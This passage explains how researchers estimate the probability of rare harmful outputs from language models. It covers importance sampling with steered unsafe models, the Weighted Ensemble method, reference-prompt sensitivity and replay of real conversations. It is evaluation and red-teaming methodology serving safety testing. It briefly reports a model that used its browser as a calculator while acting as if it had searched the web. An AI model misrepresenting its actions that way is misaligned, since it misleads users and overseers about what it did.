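Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the rare outcome is common. It then weights each result by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. If half of 500 samples from the proposal are harmful, and each of those was 5,000 times more likely under the proposal than under the original, the estimated probability of harm is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A direct sample of 500 would usually contain no harmful output.

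Angell and colleagues apply this to a model's answers to a fixed prompt. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample answers from that version, and weight each answer by the ratio of the two models' probabilities of producing it. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights.

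One answer per prompt is not enough to reach the tail. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each once, but to 74% of the 313 at least once when asked each 10,000 times.

Liu and colleagues, who propose a competing method, found larger errors in Angell's. With 1,024 samples per run, the estimates from Angell's method were off from the reference probability by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and harassment, and 129% for illegal goods. Estimates from the new method were off by 14%, 16% and 26%. But the comparison provides little evidence about very rare outputs, because the disinformation probability was 2.6%, which 1,024 ordinary samples would usually estimate to within about 20%.

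Their own method, Weighted Ensemble, always samples from the original model. It pauses partway through writing many responses, copies the ones that look likely to become harmful, and drops some of the others. When it copies a response, it divides its weight among the copies, so the total probability stays the same. On a toxic-story task with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best versions needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. The average of their estimates over 40 runs was accurate, but the standard deviation of a single run's estimate was larger than the probability.

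Weighted Ensemble may have a bigger advantage for measuring a whole tail. Liu and colleagues collected samples aimed at toxicity scores above 5 and reused them to estimate the chance of a score above 3. Angell's importance-sampling method was only 3% off at the higher threshold but 58% too low at the lower one, because its proposal rarely produced the milder outputs. Its estimated chance of exceeding the threshold fell 2.7-fold between 3 and 5, while the true chance fell 6.6-fold, so a tail fitted to those estimates would have looked much heavier than it was. Weighted Ensemble's errors at the lower threshold were between 1% and 14%. A developer using importance sampling could avoid the problem by building a separate proposal for each threshold.

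Importance sampling can also search over prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random inputs would make a small model choose a particular next token. They used about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for direct sampling to find most of these events even once.

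Two versions of importance sampling gave the best estimates, ahead of methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated. The simplest extrapolation method assumed a normal distribution for the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and it did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. This suggests that extrapolating from a distribution chosen for convenience can give poor estimates, though the models had at most four layers and each behaviour was a single token.

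Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can be used for importance sampling if the analyst can compute the necessary probability ratios. The analyst could then use an automated attack both to find failures and to estimate how common they are.

### Which prompts the probability describes

Each of these estimates is relative to a reference distribution, and changing that distribution can affect the estimate more than changing the model does. RARETRAP builds its prompts from random points in the vocabulary space of a second, "surrogate" model, so the 40 chosen tokens need not form a sensible request. When Eshra and colleagues changed the surrogate, some estimates changed by a factor of nearly 60. They describe the results as controlled measures for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

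Rewording a request can have an even larger effect. Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender at 5 in a trillion, but at 1.5 in 1,000 for one paraphrase. Direct sampling can't check the first figure, but the second is enough to show that a reassuring estimate for one wording doesn't carry over to another.

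Kaur notes that without an assumption linking test prompts to real ones, even a perfect test result places no limit on harm in deployment, because all the failures could come from prompts that the test almost never includes. When Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the benchmark prompts differ from real attacks.

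Replaying real conversations is the most direct way to narrow the gap. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured. The worst was 21 times too low, for a fault in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software. Changes in users' prompts would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error. These results are encouraging for common misbehaviour, but they don't test the tail, where a few unusual prompts can largely determine the result. The sample also left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files.

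Williams and colleagues suggest combining real conversations with oversampling. Suppose a developer has 65 million past conversations, and a filter that takes little compute flags the 1% that would produce 90% of the harmful outputs. Replaying all the flagged conversations and a random 1% of the rest takes about 1.3 million responses. The flagged group yields about 58,500 harmful outputs, and the rest about 65, each counted 100 times to correct for the sampling. If the filter misses the most severe kind of harm, the tail estimate will depend on whether any of those 65 is an example of it.

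Methods like these could greatly reduce the need to extrapolate, since the two families in the worked example give nearly the same estimate at one in a million once the data reach the 1-in-100,000 point. The measurements would still hold only for the chosen prompts, and attackers change theirs. To address this, Wu and Hilton suggest a reference distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive. But an estimate of one in a billion under such a distribution would not be reassuring by itself, because the failures might all come from one phrase, and anyone who published it could make them common.
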